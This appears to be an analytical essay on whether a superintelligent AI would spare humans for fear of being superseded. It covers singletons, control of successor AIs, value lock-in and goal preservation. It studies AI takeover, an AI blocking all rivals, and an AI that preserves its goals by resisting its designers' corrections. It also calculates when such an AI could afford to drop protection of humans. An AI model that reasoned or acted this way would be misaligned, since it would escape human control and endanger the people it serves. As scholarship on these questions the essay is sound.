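# Would a powerful AI protect the weak for fear of being superseded? Singletons and control over successors

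## The argument from being superseded, and two replies to it

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a system far more capable than humans, with goals of its own, would destroy humans or take what they have simply because they were in its way or made of matter it could use. Most proposals for avoiding this try to give the system good goals or keep it under human control. A smaller group of arguments, including the obsolescence argument, takes the system's goals as given and looks for a selfish reason why it might leave the weak alone. According to the obsolescence argument, however powerful an AI becomes, something stronger will one day overtake it. It will then want the strong to follow a rule against destroying or dispossessing those they have overtaken, so it should follow that rule now, while it is the strong one.

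Such a rule is a protective norm. Here, an agent is superseded once another agent has become more powerful and could destroy or dispossess it. A norm that developed among machines might cover only machines, so an AI could follow it and still wipe out humanity. This gap in the argument is serious, but it is separate from two other objections, which arise even if the norm would cover humans. The AI may have no future rivals, or it may control its successors.

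### Good's rule and Vinge's doubt

The idea predates most of the field. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and then asked how bad the world after that might be. His answers ranged from human extinction to a future in which minds of roughly human level are components of larger ones. He then recalled a proposal by the mathematician I. J. Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

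Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and in his notes he asks readers for help. The wording is therefore Vinge's, and whatever reasons Good gave are missing. Vinge called the rule "a wonderful, paradoxical idea", added that most of his friends did not believe it, and said the difficulty was that "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

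The argument is hard to articulate because the agent expected to return the kindness is not the one who received it. Among rough equals, the ordinary golden rule benefits those who follow it, since a neighbour helped today can return the favour tomorrow. Under Good's version, the inferior has nothing to return, so the reward has to come from a superior who gained nothing from the original kindness and may not exist yet. That superior might keep the rule because it, too, expects something stronger to come along, but then its reason depends on a still stronger agent, whose reason depends on another. If everyone knew which agent would be last, that agent would have no reason to keep the rule, the one before it could expect nothing in return for keeping it, and so on back to the first. The rule could therefore work only where no agent can be sure of being last.

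Vinge also quotes a much better known passage from 1965, in which Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". That is a reason to expect any given machine to be followed by a stronger one. But in Good's account each machine designs the one that overtakes it, so it has some control over what its successor is like.

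### Letters to a future AI

Some writers have addressed the argument directly to AI. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) summarises an open letter written on the assumption that such a system will read what people have written about AI. The letter is aimed at a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is indifferent to humans. Among other things, Turchin proposes a deal between humans, the AI and other future intelligences, including "future versions of the AI", to preserve the lives and values of earlier generations of AI creators.

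The full text, Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), reaches the argument through a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver would take a man stranded in the desert to town for money, but the man can pay only after they arrive, when he no longer has any reason to. If the driver foresees this, he drives on. An AI that already exists is like the hitchhiker in town, because humans have made it and nothing now compels it to repay them. Turchin replies that the AI will be in the driver's position if it ever expects to create another AI. It will need that AI to be cooperative, and the best way to pass on a cooperative disposition is to have one and show it. He writes that "your own future will cooperate with you if you cooperate with your past". Later in the letter he compares this to a family in which parents invest in children who will invest in grandchildren. He includes the AI's own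 "grandchildren" in the deal, since they would take the way the first AI treated humans as evidence about its character.

Chakrabarti (2025) revised a different letter, which four other writers had posted on the forum LessWrong two years earlier. He asks the AI to suppose that no existing agent threatens it, and argues that it might still create agents that do. The speed of light limits its control over distant sub-agents, whose goals may drift from its own. Sparing humanity would help establish "the norm of not eliminating their creators", and agents that followed this norm would be less dangerous to the AI. Chakrabarti allows an exception for overridingly strong reasons, which is a large loophole in a rule meant to restrain powerful agents.

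These passages are a small part of each letter. Turchin offers around forty arguments, many of which rely on the threat that the AI may be inside a test simulation, and he puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 percent. In each passage that makes the obsolescence argument, the AI fears something it has created. This gives the AI a concrete reason to worry, but it also gives the AI more direct ways to stay safe than treating humans well.

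### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A more powerful agent will supersede the AI, or there is at least a fair chance of it.
2. The AI will not control that agent.
3. The way the AI treats weaker agents now affects how that agent will treat the AI.
4. Keeping the protective norm costs the AI less than the resulting protection is worth.

The difficulty Vinge raises for the third premise is explaining how a record of kindness to humans could influence a later, stronger machine. Turchin describes three possible ways in the letter. A successor may adopt the disposition its maker displays, or it may treat the maker's record as evidence that the maker is trustworthy. The two may also reason alike. Turchin argues that an AI that chooses to cooperate can regard itself as choosing for every other AI that has read the same text and is thinking the same thoughts.

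None of the three is secure. A successor that learns to be kind to humans need not be kind to outdated machines. Trustworthiness is valuable in a partner one has to rely on, but an agent strong enough to dispossess the old AI may not have to rely on it for anything. A successor will reason as its predecessor did only if their situations are alike, and they are not alike if the successor knows that nothing stronger will ever come. Chakrabarti concedes in a note that his intuitions about norms come from human conditions, such as short lives, short distances and similar minds, and will probably not apply to an advanced AI without significant modification.

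Still, even a slight link between how an AI treats the weak and how a successor later treats that AI may give the AI enough reason to protect the weak, if protecting them takes few resources. One can calculate how strong the link must be.

### The condition

Put everything the AI values on a scale where 1 is the whole. Four quantities then decide whether keeping the norm pays:

- **Exposure (p)** is the chance that an agent outside the AI's control supersedes it.
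- **Responsiveness (d)** is how much the AI's own keeping of the norm raises the chance that its superseder spares it.
- **Loss (L)** is the share of what the AI values that disappears if its superseder does not spare it.
- **Cost (c)** is the share of what it values that the AI gives up by keeping the norm.

Suppose the superseder would spare the AI with probability s₁ if it has kept the norm and s₀ if it has not. The AI can then expect:

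- if it keeps the norm: 1 − c − p × (1 − s₁) × L
- if it does not: 1 − p × (1 − s₀) × L

Subtract the second line from the first and what remains is p × (s₁ − s₀) × L − c. The difference s₁ − s₀ is the responsiveness d. Keeping the norm therefore pays when

**p × d × L > c**

Because d is a difference between two probabilities, it can never be more than 1. It is 0 if the superseder would spare everyone or if it would spare nobody, because in either case the AI's conduct changes nothing. The obsolescence argument therefore needs a superseder whose mercy depends on the AI's conduct, and hoping for one that is kind regardless doesn't support it.

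Turchin estimates that benevolence would use less than 0.1 percent of an AI's resources, so we can set c = 0.001. Purely for illustration, suppose the AI has an even chance of being superseded (p = 0.5) and stands to lose most of what it values (L = 0.8). Then p × L is 0.4, and d must exceed 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.0025. If a good record raised the AI's chance of mercy from 30 percent to 30.3 percent, it would have reason to keep the norm. The argument can look so strong because almost any link between conduct and treatment is enough.

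If p is instead 0.0001, one chance in ten thousand, and the other values stay the same, p × L falls to 0.00008 and d would have to exceed 12.5. That is impossible, because d is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Even a superseder that spared every AI with a good record and destroyed every AI without one would not give this AI a sufficient reason. With these values of c and L, the argument fails for any p below 0.00125, or one in 800.

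Much therefore depends on how much the AI would have to give up, and Turchin offers more than one figure. Elsewhere he suggests that a millionth of the AI's resources would be enough. He also calculates a bare minimum, a space station for all of humanity. At ten tons of material per person, it would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available matter in the inner Solar System. But moving everyone to a space station and taking the Earth apart is dispossession, which a protective norm is supposed to forbid too. On his figures, the Earth makes up about half of that available solid matter, so an AI that could reach nothing further and valued matter by the ton would give up about half of its resources by leaving the planet to its inhabitants.

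| What the AI gives up | c | d must exceed, if p = 0.5 | d must exceed, if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth, for an AI limited to the inner Solar System | 0.5 | 1.25 (impossible) | 6,250 (impossible) |
| 0.1 percent of resources | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 12.5 (impossible) |
| A millionth of resources | 0.000001 | 0.0000025 | 0.0125 |
| A space station for all humans | 0.00000000001 | 0.000000000025 | 0.000000125 |

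(L is 0.8 throughout.)

The table raises a problem for both sides. A critic can't just show that the AI is very unlikely to meet a rival, because that probability has to be small compared with the share of resources the AI would give up. If that share is one millionth, even a one in ten thousand chance of meeting a rival revives the argument. A defender who cites the tiny share has to say what it would be enough to protect. Turchin accepts that human atoms would be worth more to an AI in the early stages of its development, and that preserving the entire planet would then take more resources than any of its other options. An AI spread across half the Galaxy would give up very little by sparing the Earth, but it would have decided what to do with the Earth long before then.

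### The reply from having no rivals

An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds the highest power and multipolar if several independent agents do. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Such an agent would deny the first premise, because nothing outside its control will ever supersede it. p is then close to zero, and the other variables hardly matter.

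Chakrabarti partly concedes this. In a passage on markets, he advises the AI to improve the chances that others will respect its property rights in future, but he begins the advice with "Unless you are certain of your future hegemony", so it doesn't apply to an AI that is certain.

The AI's dominance today is not enough to support this reply, because the exposure p covers its whole future. An AI with no rivals may still want to build something more capable than itself to carry on its work, and if it loses control of that successor, the successor will supersede it.

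### The reply from control over successors

A successor is a more capable system that an AI, or its developer, builds to come after it. An AI can protect itself from a successor without being kind to anyone. It can align the successor, which means making it want what its predecessor wants, or bind it, which means constraining what it can do, whatever it wants. A prudent charity founder aligns the next director by choosing someone with the same convictions, and also binds that director by writing a charter that no director can amend.

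Aligning works on L because an AI, unlike most people, may value its own survival only as a means to its goal. People mostly want to go on living, so being replaced by someone with similar opinions is little comfort to them. A paperclip maximizer values its survival only because a working paperclip maximizer usually leads to more paperclips. Turchin relies on this when he warns that, by the AI's own standards, a next generation with flawed goals would be worse than being switched off. Humans who switch the AI off will probably restart it with corrections, whereas a flawed successor that wins will not allow another attempt. For the same reason, he tells the AI not to fear shutdown where other copies with the same goals exist.

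A successor that dismantles its predecessor for parts and goes on making paperclips therefore destroys almost nothing the predecessor valued, so L is close to zero. An AI that did care about its own survival could still be safe if its successor wanted the predecessor to survive. Carelessly copying the goal would not achieve this, because the "me" in "keep me running" would then refer to the successor.

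Binding a successor lowers d. If the successor cannot harm the AI it succeeds, that AI's chance of surviving is about the same whether or not it kept the norm. So d is near zero, though L may be as high as before if the constraints break. Since p counts only agents outside the AI's control, one could instead leave a perfectly controlled successor out of p, and the conclusion would be the same. But control is rarely perfect, and aligning and binding fail in different ways, so it is better to give them separate letters.

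This reply is especially strong against the letters, because they describe an AI superseded by one it created itself. Turchin writes that an AI which expects to create another must solve the problem of controlling it, which includes giving it the correct decision theory. But an AI that can install a way of making decisions could presumably also install loyalty to its maker, without having to protect humans as an example. Teaching by example is useful only if more direct methods are unavailable or unreliable. Chakrabarti at least suggests they might be, because of the distances that would separate an AI from its sub-agents.

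With p = 0.5 and c = 0.001, control over the successor would have to bring L below 0.002 before the argument fails for every possible d. The successor would then secure more than 99.8 percent of what its predecessor values. If alignment goes fairly well and cuts the loss from 0.8 to 0.08, the argument holds as long as d exceeds 0.025, which is still a low threshold.

Binding has a similar threshold. Suppose the constraints have a 99 percent chance of holding and that, if they break, a good record would raise the AI's chance of mercy by 20 percentage points. Then d is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, just short of the 0.0025 that the baseline requires. If the constraints have a 95 percent chance of holding, d is 0.01, four times the required value, and following the norm benefits the AI. The obsolescence argument therefore still holds when control over successors is mediocre, at least while protection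 requires this little sacrifice.

An AI has good reason to aim for more than a mediocre outcome. A successor with the wrong goals would spoil the AI's work even if it left the AI running, so the AI will try to align or constrain its successor for reasons unrelated to how the strong treat the weak. The protective norm is then justified only if it reduces the remaining risk by enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

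## A single power with no rivals: Bostrom's singleton

### What counts as a singleton

In set theory, a singleton is a set with only one member. Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word in *What is a Singleton?* for a world with one agency at the top. By his definition, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

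The agency could take many forms, and Bostrom mentions a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten, and a human mind that runs on a computer, becomes superintelligent and takes over the world. An ordinary world government may not be a singleton, because it still has rivals if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach.

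Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to create, though cryptography might make some kinds harder. If he is right, a defender of the obsolescence argument can't treat an AI without rivals as a remote possibility.

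Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and LessWrong's *Singleton* entry notes that one might wipe out a civilisation when it came to power.

### Why it has no use for the norm

Bostrom's first power rules out the danger that the obsolescence argument relies on:

1. To supersede the singleton, another agent would first have to overtake it in power.
2. Any agent on the way to that point threatens the singleton's supremacy.
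3. By definition, the singleton can stop every such threat, including one that comes from something it built itself.
4. It will use this ability, because losing power would cost it much of what it values.
5. Its exposure p is therefore zero, and the condition p × d × L > c becomes 0 > c.

No cost is low enough to satisfy that. Even Turchin's space station for all humans is too expensive if the return is nothing.

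Only the fourth step goes beyond the definition. A singleton might choose not to use its power. A world republic, for example, could vote to hand control to something more capable. But it could set the terms before giving up power, so it would not need to earn mercy either.

The second power matters too, because rulers have often had a more practical reason to look after their subjects, whose work and taxes they need. A singleton that controls its whole domain and runs on machine labour may not need either. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance and any number of loyal AI systems, each at least as capable as a human. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) Such an institution would not need humans for anything its survival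 depended on, and in principle it could replace the entire population.

They think this would go far beyond what security requires. The institution could probably leave people alone if it stopped them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or escaping into space. So safety gives a singleton no strong reason to kill the weak, though it would have to spend resources watching them if it let them live.

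Finnveden and his co-authors give figures for an extreme version, with one AI guard for every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they judged similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, guarding eight billion people round the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But they say the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest of those rates, the annual bill would be about $2.3 trillion after ten years. They also expect AI systems to outnumber humans so greatly that even individual guards would use only a small part of total production. An ordinary ruler might think this worth paying for a quiet population, but a singleton with other uses for the computers would need some other reason to keep humans around.

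### Leads that end and leads that don't

An agent can be far ahead of everyone else without being a singleton. A temporary leader cannot stop others from catching up, so its exposure may be close to 1, and the obsolescence argument applies to it as much as to anyone.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for complete domination. Bostrom describes how one agency might turn such a lead into a singleton. It makes a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), then uses its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security. The singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress challenges from within.

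An agent could stop before becoming a singleton. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. It is debatable whether that monopoly was ever decisive, but an advantage that its holder does not use in time will not keep p low.

An AI in this position can protect itself either by keeping the protective norm and hoping that a future superseder will be merciful, or by blocking all future superseders. Blocking them completely is worth p × L, the whole expected loss, so an AI that does this gets nothing further from the norm. Keeping the norm is worth p × d × L, which can never be more than p × L because d is at most 1. Suppose that p is 0.1, L is 0.8 and d is 0.1. Blocking is then worth 8 percent of everything the AI values, and the norm is worth 0.8 percent. If keeping the norm uses up 0.1 percent,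 blocking is better unless it uses up more than 7.3 percent.

Fear of being superseded also gives an AI a reason to prevent any successor from arising, which should worry anyone who hopes to use the argument on a real system. A norm of protecting the weak may still be the easier way for an AI to protect itself if it is too weak to block its rivals, or if trying would mean a ruinous war. An AI with a decisive advantage will often have more incentive to block them.

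The argument fails if an AI's supremacy is permanent, but the AI would have to be very confident that it is. Suppose a good record would raise its chance of mercy by one percentage point, so d is 0.01, and L is still 0.8. If following the norm means giving up a thousandth of what the AI values, it can ignore the norm as long as p, which covers its entire future, is below one in eight. If it means giving up only a millionth, p has to be below one in 8,000. Even an AI that rules everything it can see, with no rivals, might not be that sure.

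### Factions, delegates and a world ruled by a code

Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it does. It might even be an almost invisible machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leaves people alone.

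In a world like this, the highest agency has no rivals, but the agents inside it do. For example, if two parties alternate in office in a world republic, nothing threatens the republic, but either party may lose the next election, and the winner could use the state to dispossess the loser. Each party's exposure is high. Its record in office is also likely to affect how the other party treats it later, so d may be substantial. This is close to the usual argument for minority rights. It is more secure than Good's Meta-Golden Rule because the parties keep trading places, so a party that shows restraint can later receive it from the party that benefited.

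A party that can make its hold on the state permanent loses this reason for restraint. It then has Bostrom's first power for itself, and the democratic singleton has become a dictatorship. A party also loses the reason if the constitution already protects everyone. According to LessWrong's entry, the diverse groups inside a singleton would be "guaranteed to function within strict limits". If those limits reliably stopped one faction from destroying another, a faction with a bad record would be as safe as one with a good record, and d would be zero. So factions need the norm most where power changes hands and the central guarantees are weak.

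They also need to disagree about something important. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a world in which all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures have come to share fundamentally the same values. If those values concern the state of the world rather than who runs it, a faction that loses power there loses very little.

According to *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments*, a post on the LessWrong forum, a democratic singleton would probably be only a transitional state before AI or other radical technologies arrived. If a united humanity then built an AI it could not control, it would turn out to have lacked the first power, because it could not prevent an internal threat.

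Machine singletons might have internal divisions. A singleton with a lot to do would probably work through many copies or delegates. If they all wanted only paperclips, a delegate would lose nothing it valued by being switched off in favour of a better one. But Finnveden and his co-authors warn that identical copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because human goals are partly about oneself. Each copy would pursue its own happiness and would want protection from the others.

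The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could reset its AI systems to earlier versions whenever it feared that their values had changed. An AI delegate that cared about its own continuation would be very exposed to this, but kindness to weaker agents would not save it, because its supervisors would be checking for loyalty. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that such treatment would be a severe ethical problem if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally as well. This is a moral reason to treat delegates better, which a singleton without morals could disregard.

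One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton has no ruler. He imagines a single moral code spreading until everyone follows it. The code might require followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and punish violations, the rest may find it in their interest to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers together form a singleton.

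If the protective norm were part of this code, the benefit that Vinge found so hard to articulate would be easy to identify. The other followers would reward a strong agent for sparing the weak straight away, without it having to wait for some future superior to notice its good behaviour. But this works only while the followers together are stronger than any one of them. An agent that outgrew all the others combined could break the code safely unless it feared something stronger still, in which case the obsolescence argument applies again, with the same question about p. A self-enforcing code might protect humans for a long time, but it would fail once one agent gained a decisive strategic advantage, when humans would most need it.

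### Could any power last forever?

Human regimes have tended not to last. Bryan Caplan, an economist, gave part of the reason on Econlib (2005). A totalitarian state lasts only if it can hand power to successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must either expose potential successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve this succession problem, and that the great political danger was movement towards world government. An AI that never died and governed everyone would pose both dangers.

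Removing death might not by itself make a regime last much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing were eliminated. Invasions, coups and revolutions also bring down governments. Their case for a very durable institution therefore relies on much more than immortality.

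A computer can keep several copies of the same data and use the majority version if one is damaged. If each copy of a bit independently has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The same method works for calculations, and the extra hardware needed grows only slowly with the length of the calculation. A meteorite could still destroy a computer and every copy on it, so the institution would also spread its data across the Earth and eventually across space. It could store whole minds this way and consult them whenever its original goals were unclear.

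But error correction only stops accidental changes. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals even if none of its data is corrupted. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several precautions. The institution could run a fresh copy of the original AI to judge important decisions, or give the same evidence to several copies in different orders and see whether they agree. It could also have systems that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If these precautions seemed inadequate, the institution could ban philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress, so that it never had to apply its old values to new situations.

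They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years. These claims are about what someone could build with enough effort, not how likely anyone is to build it.

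The economist Robin Hanson argues for much more doubt. *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, collects examples of systems that decay from within. Programmers add features to large software systems until the parts are so entangled that every further change is hard to make, and eventually someone discards the system and starts again. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether global governance would decay too, and suggests that a world government without competitors would also be free to entrench itself and fight over spoils. A government with a wider reach has a more diverse population, which makes internal conflict and perhaps armed rebellion more likely.

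*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, another post on the blog, disputes the idea that immortal AI would have unchanging values. It argues that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software rots despite being immortal. It also says there are good reasons to doubt that an AI would keep its values in a separate part of its design where nothing else could disturb them.

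A slow-growing firm can lose its customers to another firm, but a singleton has no rivals, so slow growth endangers it only if it becomes too inefficient to prevent an internal threat. Software is a closer parallel, but the decay that Hanson describes comes from people constantly changing a program to suit new needs. A singleton content to stay as it was could avoid much of that by freezing its design, as Finnveden and his co-authors suggest. But an AI that wanted to turn the Galaxy into paperclips would have to keep learning, and whether its values survived would depend on how separate they were from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics and habits of thought, and that if an AI's values are like that, it is hard to be confident that they will never shift.

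Distance makes this harder. Chakrabarti's letter already warned that the speed of light would weaken an AI's control over its distant sub-agents. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that each colonising expedition could carry the same error-corrected values and an agreed procedure for settling disputes when two branches met again. Supervision would be harder than copying the values. Each expedition would need its own supervisors, which would have to stay loyal while out of reach, because the centre could not step in quickly if the expedition's learning went wrong.

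In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that the most worrying scenario is a world government that is competent and has bad values, and admits that he had overlooked it. He has long feared that a world government might rot, commit civilisational suicide or prevent the colonisation of the universe. He thinks it might avoid collapse if it practised futarchy, a system he invented in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve officially stated goals, and if those goals required civilisation to survive.

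The obsolescence argument applies only if another agent supersedes the singleton. Running out of usable energy would end a singleton but does not count towards p, because no agent would have superseded it and a good record could not have helped. A rebellion does count. If a singleton had grown old and incompetent, its record might be unusually important, because the rebels would come from the population it had ruled and would know how it had treated them. However, it could have avoided that rebellion by wiping out the population while it was strong. Fear of decay therefore gives a singleton a good reason to treat its subjects well if it intends to keep them, but is a poor reason to keep them in the first place.

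The debate over how long a singleton would last leaves a little room for the argument. If kindness meant giving up a millionth of what an AI values, the AI could do without the norm only if its chance of being superseded were as low as one in 8,000, and "more likely than not" is far less certain than that. An AI that understood its own design, though, might be much surer than Finnveden or Hanson can be. If kindness meant giving up a thousandth, even a moderately confident singleton could do without the norm.

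### How big are leads today?

No present AI is close to this position. The research organisation Epoch AI compares AI models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. In July 2026 it published how long each leading model had held the lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

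Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error. It says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company led for 194 days in a row. This matters for the obsolescence argument because a developer has far more say over its own next model than over a competitor's.

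The lead was still changing in November 2026, and it wasn't clear who was ahead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. But in the Arena ranking for 16 to 22 November, which uses blind votes by users, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 came seventh, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Only 26 points separated the top ten.

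Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best of these "open-weight" models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Both figures may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

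A four-month lead leaves little time to secure permanent supremacy. But these figures describe competition between companies under present conditions, and future leads may be longer. A high score on a set of tests also does not enable a model to stop anyone from training a better one. Whether a leader could make its supremacy permanent depends mainly on what it could do in the few months it has.

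Faster research would change that. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A four-month lead was therefore about 2.7 points at the old rate and is 5 at the new one. If automated AI research made the leader ten times faster and its nearest rival stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 50 points, compared with about 33 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which were released three years apart.

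Much here depends on the assumption about the rival. If it automated its own research, copied the leader's methods or bought access to the leader's models, it could catch up in less than four months. The leader could try to prevent this by keeping its best systems to itself. There are early signs that AI speeds up programming, but they fall well short of a tenfold acceleration of research as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later.

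Even a 50-point lead would not automatically give an AI control of the world. The AI would have to turn better thinking into weapons, factories and surveillance systems before its rivals caught up. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that many predictions about automated research consider only the growing capability of AI models, without seriously analysing how hard the resulting technology would be to build. If that technology takes years to build, a lead of a few months may run out first, and an AI that knew this would still have to think about what its rivals might one day do to it.

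## An AI that improves itself instead of being replaced

An AI that expects rivals to catch up can try to stay ahead by becoming more capable. It could build a successor, but the successor might supersede it. It could instead upgrade itself with faster chips or better software. The stronger machine would then be the same AI, so the upgrade would not give another agent power over it. Good's series of ever better machines would become a series of versions of one machine, which seems to have no more reason to fear its later versions than a student has to fear the graduate she will become.

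If an AI improves itself instead of being replaced, its own later versions no longer count toward p in the condition p × d × L > c. Outside rivals still count, although an AI that improves quickly may be able to hold them off.

If an upgrade gives an AI new goals, its original goals are lost just as surely as if another machine had taken over. Improving itself therefore protects an AI only if it keeps the same final goals through each change, which is called goal preservation.

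### Why an AI would want to keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One is a drive towards self-improvement. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a system has a strong reason to modify itself, because a better algorithm will improve its performance for the rest of its existence. But a modification that subtly alters its goals will make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything. It also has reason to make its goals explicit, so that its future versions, which will modify themselves too, know what to preserve.

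Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would start working against what it had wanted.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, so a paperclip maximizer can still switch from steel to aluminium if that produces more paperclips.

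Bostrom thinks that for software, the motive to keep the same final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. Advanced programs might swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. It might then make more sense to count "teleological threads", each united by its final values, than to count individuals. Keeping the same goals would be a key part of survival. On this view, an AI could replace all its components and still survive, provided it kept its final values.

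### Which agents leave their goals alone

Whether an agent will protect its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. In their model, an agent has a utility function, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. At every step it does something in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximise

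u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a constant score of r is worth 10r in total.

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function to one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues consider how three kinds of agent would treat this option:

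- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its moves, even after a change.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the changed version would act.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that normal play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and that a player who no longer cared about winning would earn 0.1. Counting from the move after the change, the agents would value their options like this:

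| Agent | Keep the utility function | Change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goals, and in the worst case it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such a change, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goals alone.

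Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by that function. If the agent considers a policy that would act less well in some situation that might arise, it foresees the lower score and keeps its present policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

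*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

The proof shows that the agent would want to keep its goals, but an AI that improves itself must also be able to keep them. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The agent also starts with the best possible policy, so it has nothing left to learn about making decisions. An AI that needs an upgrade, by contrast, has to judge a change before gaining the intelligence that the change will bring, and it may misjudge the change even if it wants to keep its goals.

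According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, current AI systems can't reshape themselves at will. They understand their own weights, the trained numbers that determine their behaviour, no better than people understand their own neurons. The supplement predicts that this will change, but warns that an AI will fix flaws according to its own idea of a flaw. For example, an AI with a drive like human curiosity might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation of the value of information.

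A realistic agent would also resist designers who had given it the wrong utility function and wanted to correct it. An AI that succeeded in preserving its goals could therefore leave humans worse off, because it would have less selfish reason to protect them and they would find it harder to give it a better reason.

### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

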